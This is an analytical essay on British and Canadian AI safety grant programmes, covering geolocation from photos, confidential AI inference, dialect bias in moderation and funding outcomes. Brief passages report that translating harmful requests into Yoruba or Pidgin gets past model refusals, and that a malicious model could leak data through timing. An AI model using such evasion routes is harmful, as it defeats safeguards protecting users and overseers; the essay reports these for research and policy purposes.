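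AI makes several steps of an accident investigation harder than in aviation. The maker may have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates, and many models give different answers to the same question, so an investigator can't simply run it again. The developer may be abroad and under no duty to hand over its records. Aspuru-Guzik's black box would solve part of this for a laboratory. The equivalent for a clinic would be a log of the recording, the model version, the note it wrote, the doctor's changes, and the time between the note's appearance and its approval. That time is easy to record and would show whether the oversight described in the safety argument was taking place.

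BRA(AI)N, short for Building Resilience and Accountability in Artificial Intelligence Navigation, is a project by Farhana Ferdousi Liza and Katherine Deane of the University of East Anglia and Shoaib Ahmed of the University of Sussex Business School. The UK AI Security Institute's list of winners gives no further description, and the title does not make clear which sector the project covers or what "navigation" means.

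Plane crashes draw investigators because everyone can see them, but many AI failures will be small and scattered, with no obvious sign that something went wrong. Suppose an AI scribe mistakes one drug for another with a similar name once in every 20,000 consultations. A surgery with 10,000 consultations a year would see this about once every two years, and its staff would reasonably treat it as a fluke. Across 1,000 such surgeries, it would happen 500 times a year. Even if staff reported only one case in ten, the 50 reports would be enough for somebody to notice the pattern, provided that they all go to the same place and the form has a field for the name of the software.

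## Privacy, language and community control of data

Three British grants and three Canadian awards deal with harms that are harder to recognise as safety problems than a wrong drug name. A stranger may work out where someone lives from a photo, a social network may delete a harmless post because its author wrote in a dialect, or a company may feed a community's records into a model without asking. Each harm affects one person or one group, and the law on privacy, discrimination or Indigenous rights may already apply. Whether it is also a safety problem for society depends largely on what changes when AI repeats it thousands of times.

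### Finding a place from a photograph

PRIV-LOC, a British project led by Shoaib Ehsan of Southampton with Jack Stilgoe of University College London and Michael Milford of Queensland University of Technology, measures how well AI can tell where someone took a photo. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) credit the AISI grant in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*. They tested 25 vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on photos stripped of location data. Each model had to guess the country, city, neighbourhood and exact place, with its reasons and coordinates, and the team measured how far each guess was from the true location.

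The photos came from four sets.

- **GPTGeoChat** has 1,000 pictures that resemble social media posts, about half of them from the United States. Roughly 85 per cent contain some writing.
- **IM2GPS** and **IM2GPS3k** have 237 and 3,000 outdoor photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr.
- **OSV5** has street-level views from 225 countries, and the team used a random sample of 500.

The table shows the share of guesses that fell within 1 km of the right place, or within 100 km for OSV5. The last column is the average share of attempts in which the model gave no usable coordinates.

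| Model | GPTGeoChat (1 km) | IM2GPS (1 km) | IM2GPS3k (1 km) | OSV5 (100 km) | No coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61% | 23% | 19% | 12% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60% | 19% | 13% | 4% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 36% | 10% | 7% | 2% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 11% | 8% | 1% | 61% |
| IDEFICS 80B | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 76% |

All 25 scores on GPTGeoChat are whole percentages, which would be very unlikely with 1,000 photos and suggests a sample of about 100. At that size, the margin of error is around ten points either way, so GPT-4.1's lead over Claude is too small to be meaningful, but both are clearly ahead of Qwen.

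Grainge and colleagues conclude that the models are better at finding people than places, which makes them less useful for purposes such as disaster response. A simpler explanation for this result may be that the models read text in the social media pictures. This makes little difference to the person in the photo, since people do post pictures with the name of the café visible behind them.

Photos of ordinary streets were much harder to locate, at least in early 2025. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on Google Street View images and found that many had a median error of under 300 km, which is close enough to identify a region but not a home. Newer models do better. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* reports that models can often identify the street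 where a casually shared photo was taken.

The team also made a browser game, the PRIV-LOC demo, in which people compete with models to locate a scene. It uses random street-level scenes, the kind on which the models did worst, so a player who beats GPT-4o might underestimate the privacy risk of their own holiday photos.

Grainge and colleagues call for safeguards, more transparent models and better protection for users, but they do not test any remedy. Their results do provide some evidence about one remedy, having the model refuse. OpenAI's o4-mini often replied that it couldn't help, yet it scored 72 per cent for naming the right country. Either it often named the country but withheld the coordinates, or the score excludes refusals.

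*Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* argues that a blanket refusal also blocks legitimate uses. A journalist checking a war photo and a stalker studying a photo of an ex-partner may type the same question. Refusal is also a weak safeguard because anyone can download Qwen's weights and run a copy that no developer supervises.

*GeoShield*, by Liu, Jia and colleagues, instead makes small changes to the photo that mislead the model. This doesn't need the developer's cooperation, which makes it adaptation in the sense Bernardi and colleagues use. But it doesn't protect photos already online and may not mislead later models, and a person can still read the name of the café.

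Stalking was possible before AI, and a skilled person can also work out where a photo was taken, but AI makes it much faster to do this to large numbers of people. Suppose a government wants to know where 10,000 supporters of an opposition party spend their time, and has one photo of each. At 20 minutes a photo, an analyst would need about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. A model that takes five seconds a photo would finish in 14 hours. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?*, which presents a policy report from PRIV-LOC, warns that people may then hold back from speaking or gathering in public. That harm also reaches people whose photos nobody has looked up. Grainge and colleagues similarly argue that privacy is an individual right that also limits the power of whoever runs the technology.

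### The people in front of the glasses

WearAI, led by Mark McGill of the University of Glasgow with Richard Jones and Tanaya Guha, studies the risks of AI in devices that people wear all day, such as smart glasses and AI pins. These risks extend to people who have never posted anything online. The project runs from 2025 to 2026, according to the university's *Funded Projects by GIST*. Two searches found no paper or tool that credits the grant. McGill also holds a European grant for work on bystander privacy that runs until 2029, so a later paper on the subject may come from that grant instead.

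Digital Watch's *AI smart glasses raise new privacy and safeguarding concerns* reports that public concern grew after the BBC found that a pair of Meta's AI glasses had recorded a woman without her consent. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a separate study of camera glasses, explains that asking permission, the usual remedy, works badly for such glasses. A website can ask each visitor about cookies once, but a passer-by is not asked and may not notice the camera, and the wearer may think of the glasses as ordinary eyewear. Face recognition could identify the passer-by before they have any chance to object.

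A little arithmetic shows when this stops being a matter between two people. If a share *p* of the public wears such glasses, someone who passes *n* people a day meets at least one wearer with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Someone who passes 500 people has a 39 per cent chance of passing at least one wearer if one person in 1,000 wears the glasses, and a chance of over 99 per cent if one in 100 does. At that point nobody can avoid them by being careful, and only rules for makers, wearers or public places would help.

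### Running a model that nobody else can see

Suppose a hospital wants to use a company's model on a computer rented from a cloud provider. The hospital must keep its patients' notes secret, the company wants to keep its model's weights secret, and neither wants to trust the provider. Confidential inference lets the hospital use the model without the provider seeing the notes or the weights, and without the hospital receiving the weights.

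1. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor hides from the provider's own software.
2. The platform measures the software inside this machine and signs a report of the result. This is called attestation.
3. The hospital and the company compare the report with the software they expect, and hand over their decryption keys only if it matches. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, describes this rule for the keys to a model's weights.
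4. The machine decrypts the notes and the weights in its protected memory, runs the model, and encrypts the answer for the hospital.

Attestation proves which software is running, but that software can read the notes and may send them out, so the hospital has to trust the code not to do that. With an AI agent, even a careful inspection of the code would not be enough, because the agent may write new code while it works.

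C3Infer, a British project led by Marios Kogias and Hamed Haddadi of Imperial College London, addresses this gap by controlling where data can go. In *Sharing is caring*, Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) put the agent, the model and the network connection in three separate protected machines. Each machine has a policy that states which others it may share memory with and whether it may contact the outside world. Trusted firmware checks that the policies agree, closes every channel they do not list, and then prevents changes to the policies. Only the network machine can reach the outside, and it is small enough to inspect. A malicious model could read every note but would have no direct way to send one out. A single signed report covers all three machines, so the hospital can check the whole system before it hands over any data.

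Splitting the work up would normally be slow, because two protected machines can exchange data only through memory the host can see, so they must encrypt every message. *CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) introduced memory that the machines share and the host cannot read. Compared with encryption, this cut the processor's work by a factor of up to 209. Several machines can also share one copy of a model. With three machines running a small Llama model, total memory use fell from 7.8 to 4.3 gigabytes, and in a separate test sharing did not slow the model's answers. Loading the policies adds about a second and a half.

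These figures come from a small development board that approximates the performance of Arm's new security features, since chips that have them are not yet widely available. The method also does not stop leaks through timing, so a malicious model could, in principle, encode a diagnosis in the length of its pauses. Hiding the weights does not stop people from learning about them from the model's answers either. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites work that extracted weights and training data from models already in use.

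Even so, C3Infer has produced more than most of the British projects. Both papers credit the AISI grant, alongside a UKRI fellowship and an Amazon award, and C3Infer's *Compartmentalized, Confidential, and Certified AI Inference* links to the code. The work also fills a gap, since *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a 2026 survey, found that most systems for confidential inference protect a single chat session rather than an agent that uses tools.

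It also fits AISI's definition because it changes the infrastructure without changing the model. Whether it makes society safer depends on who uses it. A provider that cannot see a hospital's notes is also unable to tell when another customer is mass-producing fake identity documents. Al Sadi and colleagues show that a separate machine can check everything that passes between agent and model, but the people who set up the machines decide whether to include one.

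### Making an image model forget

While C3Infer protects data that people give to a model in use, Mijung Park of the University of British Columbia is working on data that a model has already learned. Park's Canadian project concerns diffusion models, which generate images from random noise in many small steps. These models can memorise parts of their training data and reproduce them. Brooks gives social security numbers as an example of what a model might memorise, and says the project will also deal with sexual and other unsuitable images. Park plans to remove the effect of this data efficiently, without making the model worse at everything else.

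The obvious way to remove a memorised picture from an image model is to delete it from the training data and train the model again, but this is too expensive to do for every complaint. The alternatives are to change the finished model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on the picture, or to steer it away from the picture each time it generates an image. Steering is cheaper, but the picture stays in the weights, and anyone with a copy of them can turn the steering off. Steering would suit a company that runs its own model, but if people can download the model, the picture has to be removed from the weights.

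*Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) cites two conference papers on safe image generation that Park has co-written since the award. One has "training-free" in its title, so it seems to use a steering method. The papers share a subject with the grant, but as with Hadfield's paper on gossip, that does not show that they resulted from it.

### When a model misreads a dialect

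The second of CIFAR's two Solution Networks concerns Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based language that more than 140 million people speak, mostly in West Africa. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari of York University in Toronto and Blessing Ogbuokiri of Brock University direct the network, which also has members at Waterloo and two Nigerian universities. Canada's International Development Research Centre, which supports research in developing countries, partly funds it. According to Brooks, models trained on standard English often misclassify Pidgin as toxic or offensive, which can lead to censorship on social media and worse treatment by automated services.

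Researchers can measure this by giving a model the same content in both languages and comparing the results. They need at least the share of harmless messages that the model wrongly flags and the share of harmful ones that it catches. The figures below are made up.

| Filter | Harmless messages flagged | Harmful messages caught |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 2% | 90% |
| Pidgin, same settings | 12% | 60% |
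| Pidgin, after loosening the filter | 2% | 27% |

The last row uses the formula for sensitivity from Inzlicht's project on trust. Loosening the filter until it treats innocent Pidgin speakers equally, without making it better at telling harmful Pidgin from harmless, makes it miss nearly three-quarters of the abuse aimed at them. A benchmark that counted only wrong flags would score this as a complete success. Fixing the problem takes a model that understands Pidgin.

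Other researchers have already found failures of the second kind. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six language models on 400 English prompts and their translations into Yoruba and Pidgin. Most of the models refused less often in the African languages, and attacks succeeded more often. Some responses in Yoruba looked safe only because the model had failed to understand the request, so the study also includes human labels for comprehension.

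The network plans to release benchmarks for bias and safety in Pidgin, as part of an open-source toolkit that developers and policymakers could use to audit models and reduce bias. A group of citizens in Nigeria will help evaluate the data and the models, which matters because prompts translated from English will miss insults and threats that exist only in Pidgin. CIFAR called these benchmarks the first of their kind, though the red-teaming study now plans to release its own. A search by the directors' names found no paper from the network, which has until late 2027.

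### Safety as a commons

Citizens in the Pidgin project help evaluate AI systems that others build, whereas Victoria Lemieux of the University of British Columbia wants a community to govern the systems itself. Her partners are Jacob Taylor of First Nations University, Robin Billy of the Secwepemc Nation in British Columbia, and Ethan Clark of Nationsfirst Technologies. Davidson reports that the team will treat AI safety as a "common-pool resource" and draw on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics.

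A common-pool resource, like the forest in the agents' game, is hard to keep people away from, and what one user takes is no longer available to the others. Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems and found that their users often managed them well for generations, although many economists had thought that such resources needed either a private owner or state control. The lasting arrangements tended to have clear boundaries, rules that suited local conditions and that users could change, monitors who answered to the users, penalties that started small, inexpensive ways to settle disputes, and a government that respected the users' right to organise.

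Privacy fits the definition better than safety, which doesn't quite fit because one person's safety need not leave less for anyone else. Differential privacy, a standard method for publishing statistics about people, adds random noise to each answer and assigns it a privacy loss. At a loss of 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of any answer by at most about 11 per cent. These losses add up, so a community that sets a limit of 1 for its health records can allow ten such answers. If a university takes nine of them, the local clinic has one left. Somebody has to decide who gets the answers, and Ostrom's work is about how users can make such decisions together. CIFAR mentions privacy-enhancing technologies but does not say which ones the team will use.

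The team plans to write a governance model with the community and then try it in a "living lab", using it in real conditions and revising it as problems appear. It will run on decentralised infrastructure, so that no single company or ministry holds all the data. A clinic that wanted an AI scribe, for example, might have to ask a community council for permission, keep the recordings on local machines and open its logs to monitors whom the council appoints. With C3Infer's signed reports, the council could also check for itself that the scribe had no channel to the outside.

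The project covers one community and has no comparison group, so it cannot show that the model works in general, though it could show whether the council ever refused a request, whether the refusal held, and how long decisions took. The team will also combine Ostrom's theory with the Great Law of Peace, the founding law of the Haudenosaunee, whose homelands are across the continent from those of the Secwepemc. CIFAR does not explain that choice, and Ostrom's finding about local rules seems to favour starting with Secwepemc law.

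### Fairness under another name?

A critic could argue that most of this is good research on fairness or rights, labelled as safety research to get safety funding. Privacy already has regulators, and discrimination has a large literature and other funders, one of which is helping to pay for the Pidgin network. C$27 million is a small budget for a national safety programme. If every harm that affects many people counts as a safety problem, then so do spam and high rents, and the term no longer helps anyone choose between proposals.

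The usual argument for treating weaker safety in some languages as a systemic problem is that the harm is repeated across a population. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, reports that a model that is 90 per cent safe in English may be only 45 to 65 per cent safe in those languages. Health, legal and government services in countries such as Nigeria, Ghana and Senegal are adopting such models.

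Repetition alone doesn't answer the point about spam, but the reply is better when the same fault reaches a whole group at once, the people affected cannot avoid it, and the damage spreads beyond them. The Pidgin work meets all three conditions. A model's misreading affects every Pidgin speaker who uses the model, and they can hardly change how they speak. The damage spreads because anyone can translate a dangerous request into a language in which the model refuses less often, so even someone who cares only about misuse should want the gap closed.

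An average score would also hide the problem. If 95 per cent of a model's conversations are in English and 90 per cent of those are safe, but only 55 per cent of its conversations in other languages are safe, its overall score is 88 per cent. A drop of two points is unlikely to prompt an investigation. A competent safety test therefore needs to break results down by group, as fairness researchers usually do.

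PRIV-LOC and WearAI meet the conditions when one organisation watches many people, and less clearly when one person stalks another. Park's project is mostly work on models, which AISI would have excluded from its systemic programme. Lemieux's project is the hardest to defend as safety research in the usual sense, because it is about who has the right to decide. A Nation might reject an AI tool that every outside test had found safe.

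## What counted as success, and what followed

In its guidance to British applicants, UKRI gave two main criteria for judging the first phase. The grants should identify promising directions for larger awards in a second phase and help the grant holders and others reach a shared understanding of systemic AI safety. Neither funder planned to judge its programme by counting papers. Grant holders in the British programme had to attend regular meetings and present their work in progress.

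Both criteria are hard to check from outside. Programme officers could have learned a lot from a project that published nothing, and if the 20 teams agreed on a definition of systemic safety, they do not seem to have published it. The first criterion also depends on a second phase, since a promising direction is of little use if nobody funds work on it.

The guidance is firmer about publication. Grant holders keep the rights to what they produce but must make every reasonable effort to get the knowledge to the public. They must also release any software under an open-source licence, unless UKRI agrees otherwise in writing. The software rule could affect SeaBot Maritime, which is turning its wind farm simulator into a training product, at least for any software the grant paid for.

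Canada's agreement with CIFAR lists results that are easier to recognise, such as new knowledge, trained people who stay in the field, collaboration and research that policymakers can use. The same list would suit almost any research programme. CIFAR could achieve everything on it without making any public service safer, though it is hard to see how a ministry could write a safety target into a research contract.

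### Six results from 44 awards

Five of the 20 British projects and one of the 24 Canadian projects have produced something that credits the grant or that other evidence ties closely to it.

| Project | Papers and reports | Tools | Input to policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3Infer (Imperial College London) | Two papers | Code for running AI confidentially | None known |
| PRIV-LOC (Southampton) | One paper, one policy report | Browser game | The policy report |
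| Cooperation between agents (King's College London) | One paper | Software for testing models | None known |
| Disinformation in crises (Alan Turing Institute) | One report | None | Proposals to government and Ofcom; evidence to Meta's Oversight Board |
| Maritime operators (King's College London and partners) | None | Simulator | None known |
| CIPHER (Canada) | None | Platform for finding influence campaigns | None known |

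Two more British projects come close to having a result that credits the grant. The CrediBench paper on credible websites has all three leads of the Oxford misinformation project among its authors, and the Ulster team has presented early findings on judges and AI at conferences. The other 13 have no known result of this kind. No law, regulation or official policy in either country is known to have changed because of these awards.

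The count is a minimum, because teams may still be writing up their work or may have left the funder out of their acknowledgements. It is also unfair to Canada, because only CIFAR's first ten grants, which ran for a year from mid-2025, have had time to finish. The others run into 2027 or 2028.

A paper's credit to a grant does not show that the work depended on it. The C3Infer papers also credit a UKRI fellowship and an Amazon award, and the King's team had published its basic method before the grant began. Some of this work would probably have appeared without the grants, perhaps later or on a smaller scale.

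### The second phase

In 2024 the AI Safety Institute promised to invite bids for "more substantial proposals" once the exploratory grants were under way. UKRI added in its guidance that results from the first phase would help guide funding in the second.

There is no sign that AISI ever opened that second phase. The 2025 version of the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page reported that applications had closed and 20 projects were under way, and by 2026 AISI listed the programme among its past ones. There seems to be no public record of what happened to the £4.5 million that ministers had kept for later phases.

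The dates suggest that the AI Safety Institute (AISI) chose its next direction without waiting for the results. In its *Systemic Safety Grants* notice, AISI asked successful applicants to be ready to start on 5 February 2025 and to spend the money over 12 months. It opened its next fund on 5 March 2025, only four weeks after that start date.

### The Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project

The new Challenge Fund was worth £5 million and offered grants of up to £200,000 to researchers anywhere in the world. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* called it the first grant fund created under the AI Security Institute. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches challenge fund* lists the fund's four priorities: safeguards against misuse, protocols for controlling AI, alignment of AI with human intentions, and the resilience of systems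 and infrastructure.

Only the last of these matches the systemic programme. If the money were split evenly, resilience would get £1.25 million, enough for about six grants of the maximum size. The notices came out before the awards, so they cannot show how AISI divided the money. The fund was for universities and non-profit organisations, which would have ruled out a company like Newton's Tree as a lead. It closed on 1 August 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025).

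The Alignment Project, the international fund through which four Canadian teams won awards, is much larger. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 new partners had raised this to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

| | Systemic Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
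|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Money | £4 million in the first phase | £5 million | £27 million |
| Size of grant | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Place of systemic work | The whole subject | One of four priorities | Some projects |

More than 800 applications arrived from 42 countries, and AISI funded 60 of them, or about one in 13. That is nearly the same rate as in the systemic programme. But awards averaged about £450,000, more than twice the largest systemic grant, and winners could also get computing power and regular advice from AISI's alignment researchers.

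AISI described three of the 60 projects to show their range, and one of them is partly systemic. In that project, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, with colleagues, plan to design institutions and "rules of the game" around AI systems already in use. They will also study "memory design", or choosing what a system remembers and forgets. The rules would pass AISI's old test for systemic work because they don't change the model, but memory design probably would not. The other two projects concern how models reason and how developers train them.

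Of the four Canadian teams, only Zhijing Jin's, which studies groups of agents, comes near systemic safety. Two of the seven projects therefore have a systemic side, and none is wholly about a hospital, a court or a workplace. AISI picked its three examples for variety, and seven is a small sample of 60, so the true share of projects with a systemic side could be quite different. A low share would not be surprising, since the fund exists to make AI follow human intentions.

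The two programmes may have competed for some of the same researchers. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* includes a question about whether unsuccessful applicants to the first systemic phase could reuse their applications. A proposal to study emergency services would have needed substantial changes to suit the Alignment Project.

One of AISI's three examples is Bengio's non-profit, LawZero. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, but AISI's announcement does not explain how the fund handled Bengio's two roles.

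In the same release, the government promised a second round for summer 2026, but that round does not seem to have opened either. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) said on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to run further academic grant programmes. AISI had by then announced follow-up rounds for two funds and, as far as outsiders can tell, run neither, so university teams can't rely on these announcements when deciding whether to keep a researcher for another year.

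The institute itself is not short of money. On 24 October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million for AISI to spend on testing models, research and technical standards. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't mention outside grants when it describes this money. The unspent £4.5 million is less than 4 per cent of the new sum. The same package includes £10 million a year for understanding how AI will change jobs and industry. That subject was on AISI's original list of systemic problems, and it will now get more each year than the whole systemic programme was promised.

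### Canada's money against the calendar

CIFAR reviewed its first year in January 2026, and Davidson reported 12 research projects, more than 55 experts and C$2.4 million. That sum equals the total of ten Catalyst Grants of C$100,000 and two Solution Networks of C$700,000, so it is the money promised over the life of the awards, not the amount spent in 2025.

Davidson gave three examples of the year's work, but only CIPHER is among CIFAR's 12 announced awards. The others are an AI Safety Studio at Mila, the Montreal institute, which works on the risks of companion chatbots, and a study by Toronto's Vector Institute of the reliability of 11 leading AI models. Federal money may have paid for them in some other way, since both institutes are partners in the programme, but Davidson does not say how they were funded.

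Amii, Alberta's AI institute, keeps its Catalyst projects separate from its work on frontier models. Lefaivre Škopac (2026), in *Amii Trust & Safety*, credits the Catalyst projects to Matt Taylor, Mijung Park and James Benoit, a postdoctoral fellow, and separately describes a five-person team that is starting to study weaknesses in frontier models.

The table adds up the 24 awards that CIFAR had announced by the end of March 2026.

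| Awards | Total | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Catalyst Grants | C$1 million | The typical amount for each grant |
| 2 Solution Networks | C$1.4 million | An upper limit, because another agency helps to pay for one network |
| 4 Alignment Project awards | C$0.66 million to C$1 million | First-year awards, and the full sum CIFAR pledged |
| 8 Catalyst Projects | C$1 million to C$1.12 million | "Over C$1 million", and the upper limit |
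| All | C$4.1 million to C$4.5 million | |

That is 15 to 17 per cent of the C$27 million. By the same date, 508 of the agreement's 1,604 days had passed, or 32 per cent. The true share may be a little lower, because part of the C$1 million for alignment might come from outside the agreement. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada describes that money as a partnership that CAISI signed. The share may also be higher if CIFAR counts its running costs or work at the three institutes, which are not included in a tally of awards.

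By early December 2026, 47 per cent of the agreement's term had passed. CIFAR had been committing about C$3 million a year, and would have to commit about C$7.5 million a year to use up the rest of the money by March 2029. A slow start is normal for a programme that began with no applicants, reviewers or funding calls, but a two-year award has to start by the end of March 2027 to finish within the agreement.

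The second call for Solution Networks could have narrowed the gap. According to Memorial University, it had one stream on synthetic content and one on AI safety in the Global South. These closely match the subjects of the first two networks, fake evidence in court and Nigerian Pidgin. CIFAR therefore seems to have picked promising directions from a first round and funded more work on them, which AISI had only planned to do. No winners are known, but three more networks at C$700,000 each would have raised the committed share to about a quarter.

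In June 2026 the Canadian federal government promised C$50 million to expand CAISI, equal to its original budget. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists three purposes for the money: tracking new risks, technical research and transparent evaluations of models. CIFAR's researchers could take part in this work, but the strategy does not earmark any of the money for grants.

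The C$150 million for LawZero came in September. AI minister Evan Solomon called Canada's role in the effort "very leading" (Global News, *Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety, minister says*, 2026). The investment is about 150 times what CIFAR gave the eight social science projects it chose in March.

### The partnership of October 2026

On 13 October 2026 the two governments renewed the AI safety partnership they announced in May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) includes "furthering societal resilience" in its opening summary. Its detailed commitments fall into three areas.

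- **Standards.** The two countries will work on AI security standards that each can recognise.
- **Information.** They will share more about AI security, using the Five Eyes intelligence alliance for sensitive reports, and will exchange lessons on domestic resilience.
- **Technical work.** They will compare notes on frontier models and evaluation methods, and explore staff exchanges and joint evaluations.

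The announcement has one sentence on societal resilience, about sharing lessons, and allocates no money to it. It mentions neither grant programme, though the grants would give the two institutes something to share. Both countries have funded teams working on false content, groups of AI agents and the certification of AI for particular uses, and several of those teams have probably run into the same problems.

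### Too small and too short

Catherine Régis, the co-director of the Canadian programme, saw no easy answer to the gap between public grants and company budgets. The journalist Tom Quinn raised a similar doubt about the Alignment Project, asking whether spending on safety could keep pace with the industry's growth. That doubt applies even more to the UK's systemic safety grants, which had £4 million compared with the Alignment Project's £27 million.

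The comparison with industry is not quite fair to the systemic grants. A company that builds models has little reason to study whether a union can report harm caused by those models, so even a small grant can achieve a lot on a question nobody else is funding. AISI also never meant the first grants to be enough.

The length of the grants is a more serious problem. Three of the five British projects with results, on confidential computing, photographs and cooperating agents, needed little more than computers and public data. The projects that needed access to NHS clinics, union members, councils or judges have so far produced nothing beyond conference talks. Those institutions are slow to let researchers in, but they are the ones that systemic safety is supposed to be about. The Edinburgh project on games is an exception, because it needed no such access and has no known paper either. Even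 so, a one-year grant probably favours the work that most resembles ordinary computer science.

Canada's later Catalyst awards give teams two years instead of one but less money each year. This suits a survey that follows voters over many months more than it suits a project that has to hire engineers.

### Alignment first?

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, argued at the launch of the Alignment Project that misaligned and highly capable systems could act beyond human control, and said that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development". Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of alignment research, had spent only about $12 million on it in the previous year.

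Irving's reasoning becomes an argument against systemic grants if money is scarce, though he did not make that argument himself. Excellent reporting rules do little to protect a hospital from an AI system that nobody can control. If that danger is likely and close, the money for those rules would be better spent elsewhere.

One of two good replies comes from Bernardi and colleagues, who point out that some developers will release models without safeguards no matter what the best laboratories achieve. Better alignment at one company doesn't protect a clinic that uses another company's model.

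The other consideration is who else would fund the research. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon all support the Alignment Project, and they would benefit directly from models that behave as intended. They have much less reason to fund a study that might advise hospitals to buy fewer of their products. Moving the £4 million of systemic grants into alignment would have made the Alignment Project about 15 per cent larger and left AISI with no systemic programme. Someone who thinks alignment matters far more could still reasonably prefer to keep both.

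### From safety to security

AISI changed its name in February 2025, and three weeks later the UK government presented the Challenge Fund as part of the institute's "renewed security focus". Resilience, the whole subject of the October 2024 call, became one of four priorities. AISI may have narrowed its idea of safety to defence against attackers.

Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, described the Challenge Fund's aims more broadly, listing human oversight of autonomous systems and a society more resilient to emerging threats alongside protection from misuse. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, also argued for a whole-society approach to resilience. According to the Cabinet Office, the government was looking at how to identify and report near misses, and how to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that escape human oversight. The near-miss work resembles Carl Macrae's project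 on learning from AI incidents, though there is no sign that the government's plan draws on it.

The government has not dropped the subject, but its emphasis has shifted. In the same Cabinet Office announcement, Narayan said he wanted to make Britain an exceptionally hard target for attackers who use AI. By a rough count, only six of the 20 systemic grants are about someone with bad intentions, such as a propagandist, a stalker or a hacker. The rest are mostly about what goes wrong when everyone means well, as when a doctor stops reading the notes or a council relies on a form. A security institute could easily overlook those cases because they involve no attacker.

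### Safety in the service of adoption

Ministers in both countries defend safety spending as a way to get more people to use AI. "We can only unlock the full power of AI if people trust it," Narayan said when OpenAI joined the Alignment Project. The Canadian strategy states that trust "is not a brake on innovation", and aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12 to 60 per cent by 2034. According to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*, the strategy treats safety as part of the infrastructure for adoption and public trust. The official purpose of the federal programme that funds CIFAR also includes "adoption and deployment".

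The argument may persuade a finance minister who does not worry about AI to fund safety research for the sake of growth. A badly chosen system also has no benefit if staff abandon it.

The strategy's own figures make the link look weaker than ministers suggest. It ranks Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI and calls low trust and low literacy the main obstacles to wider use. But it also reports that 78 per cent of the businesses that have not adopted AI do not see how it would benefit what they sell, a view that better safety research would not change.

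Trust can also grow without any system getting safer. Michael Inzlicht's project addresses the risk that an AI system's warm manner may lead doctors to accept bad advice. A ministry that measured success by the number of users would count those doctors as a success. The more important measure is whether people trust the systems that deserve it, and finding that out sometimes means telling a sector to delay adoption.

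None of the funded projects is known to have given that advice so far. The strategy's planned Canada Trusted AI Certification programme may face the question before the researchers do, because a certifier eventually has to reject a product that someone wants to sell.
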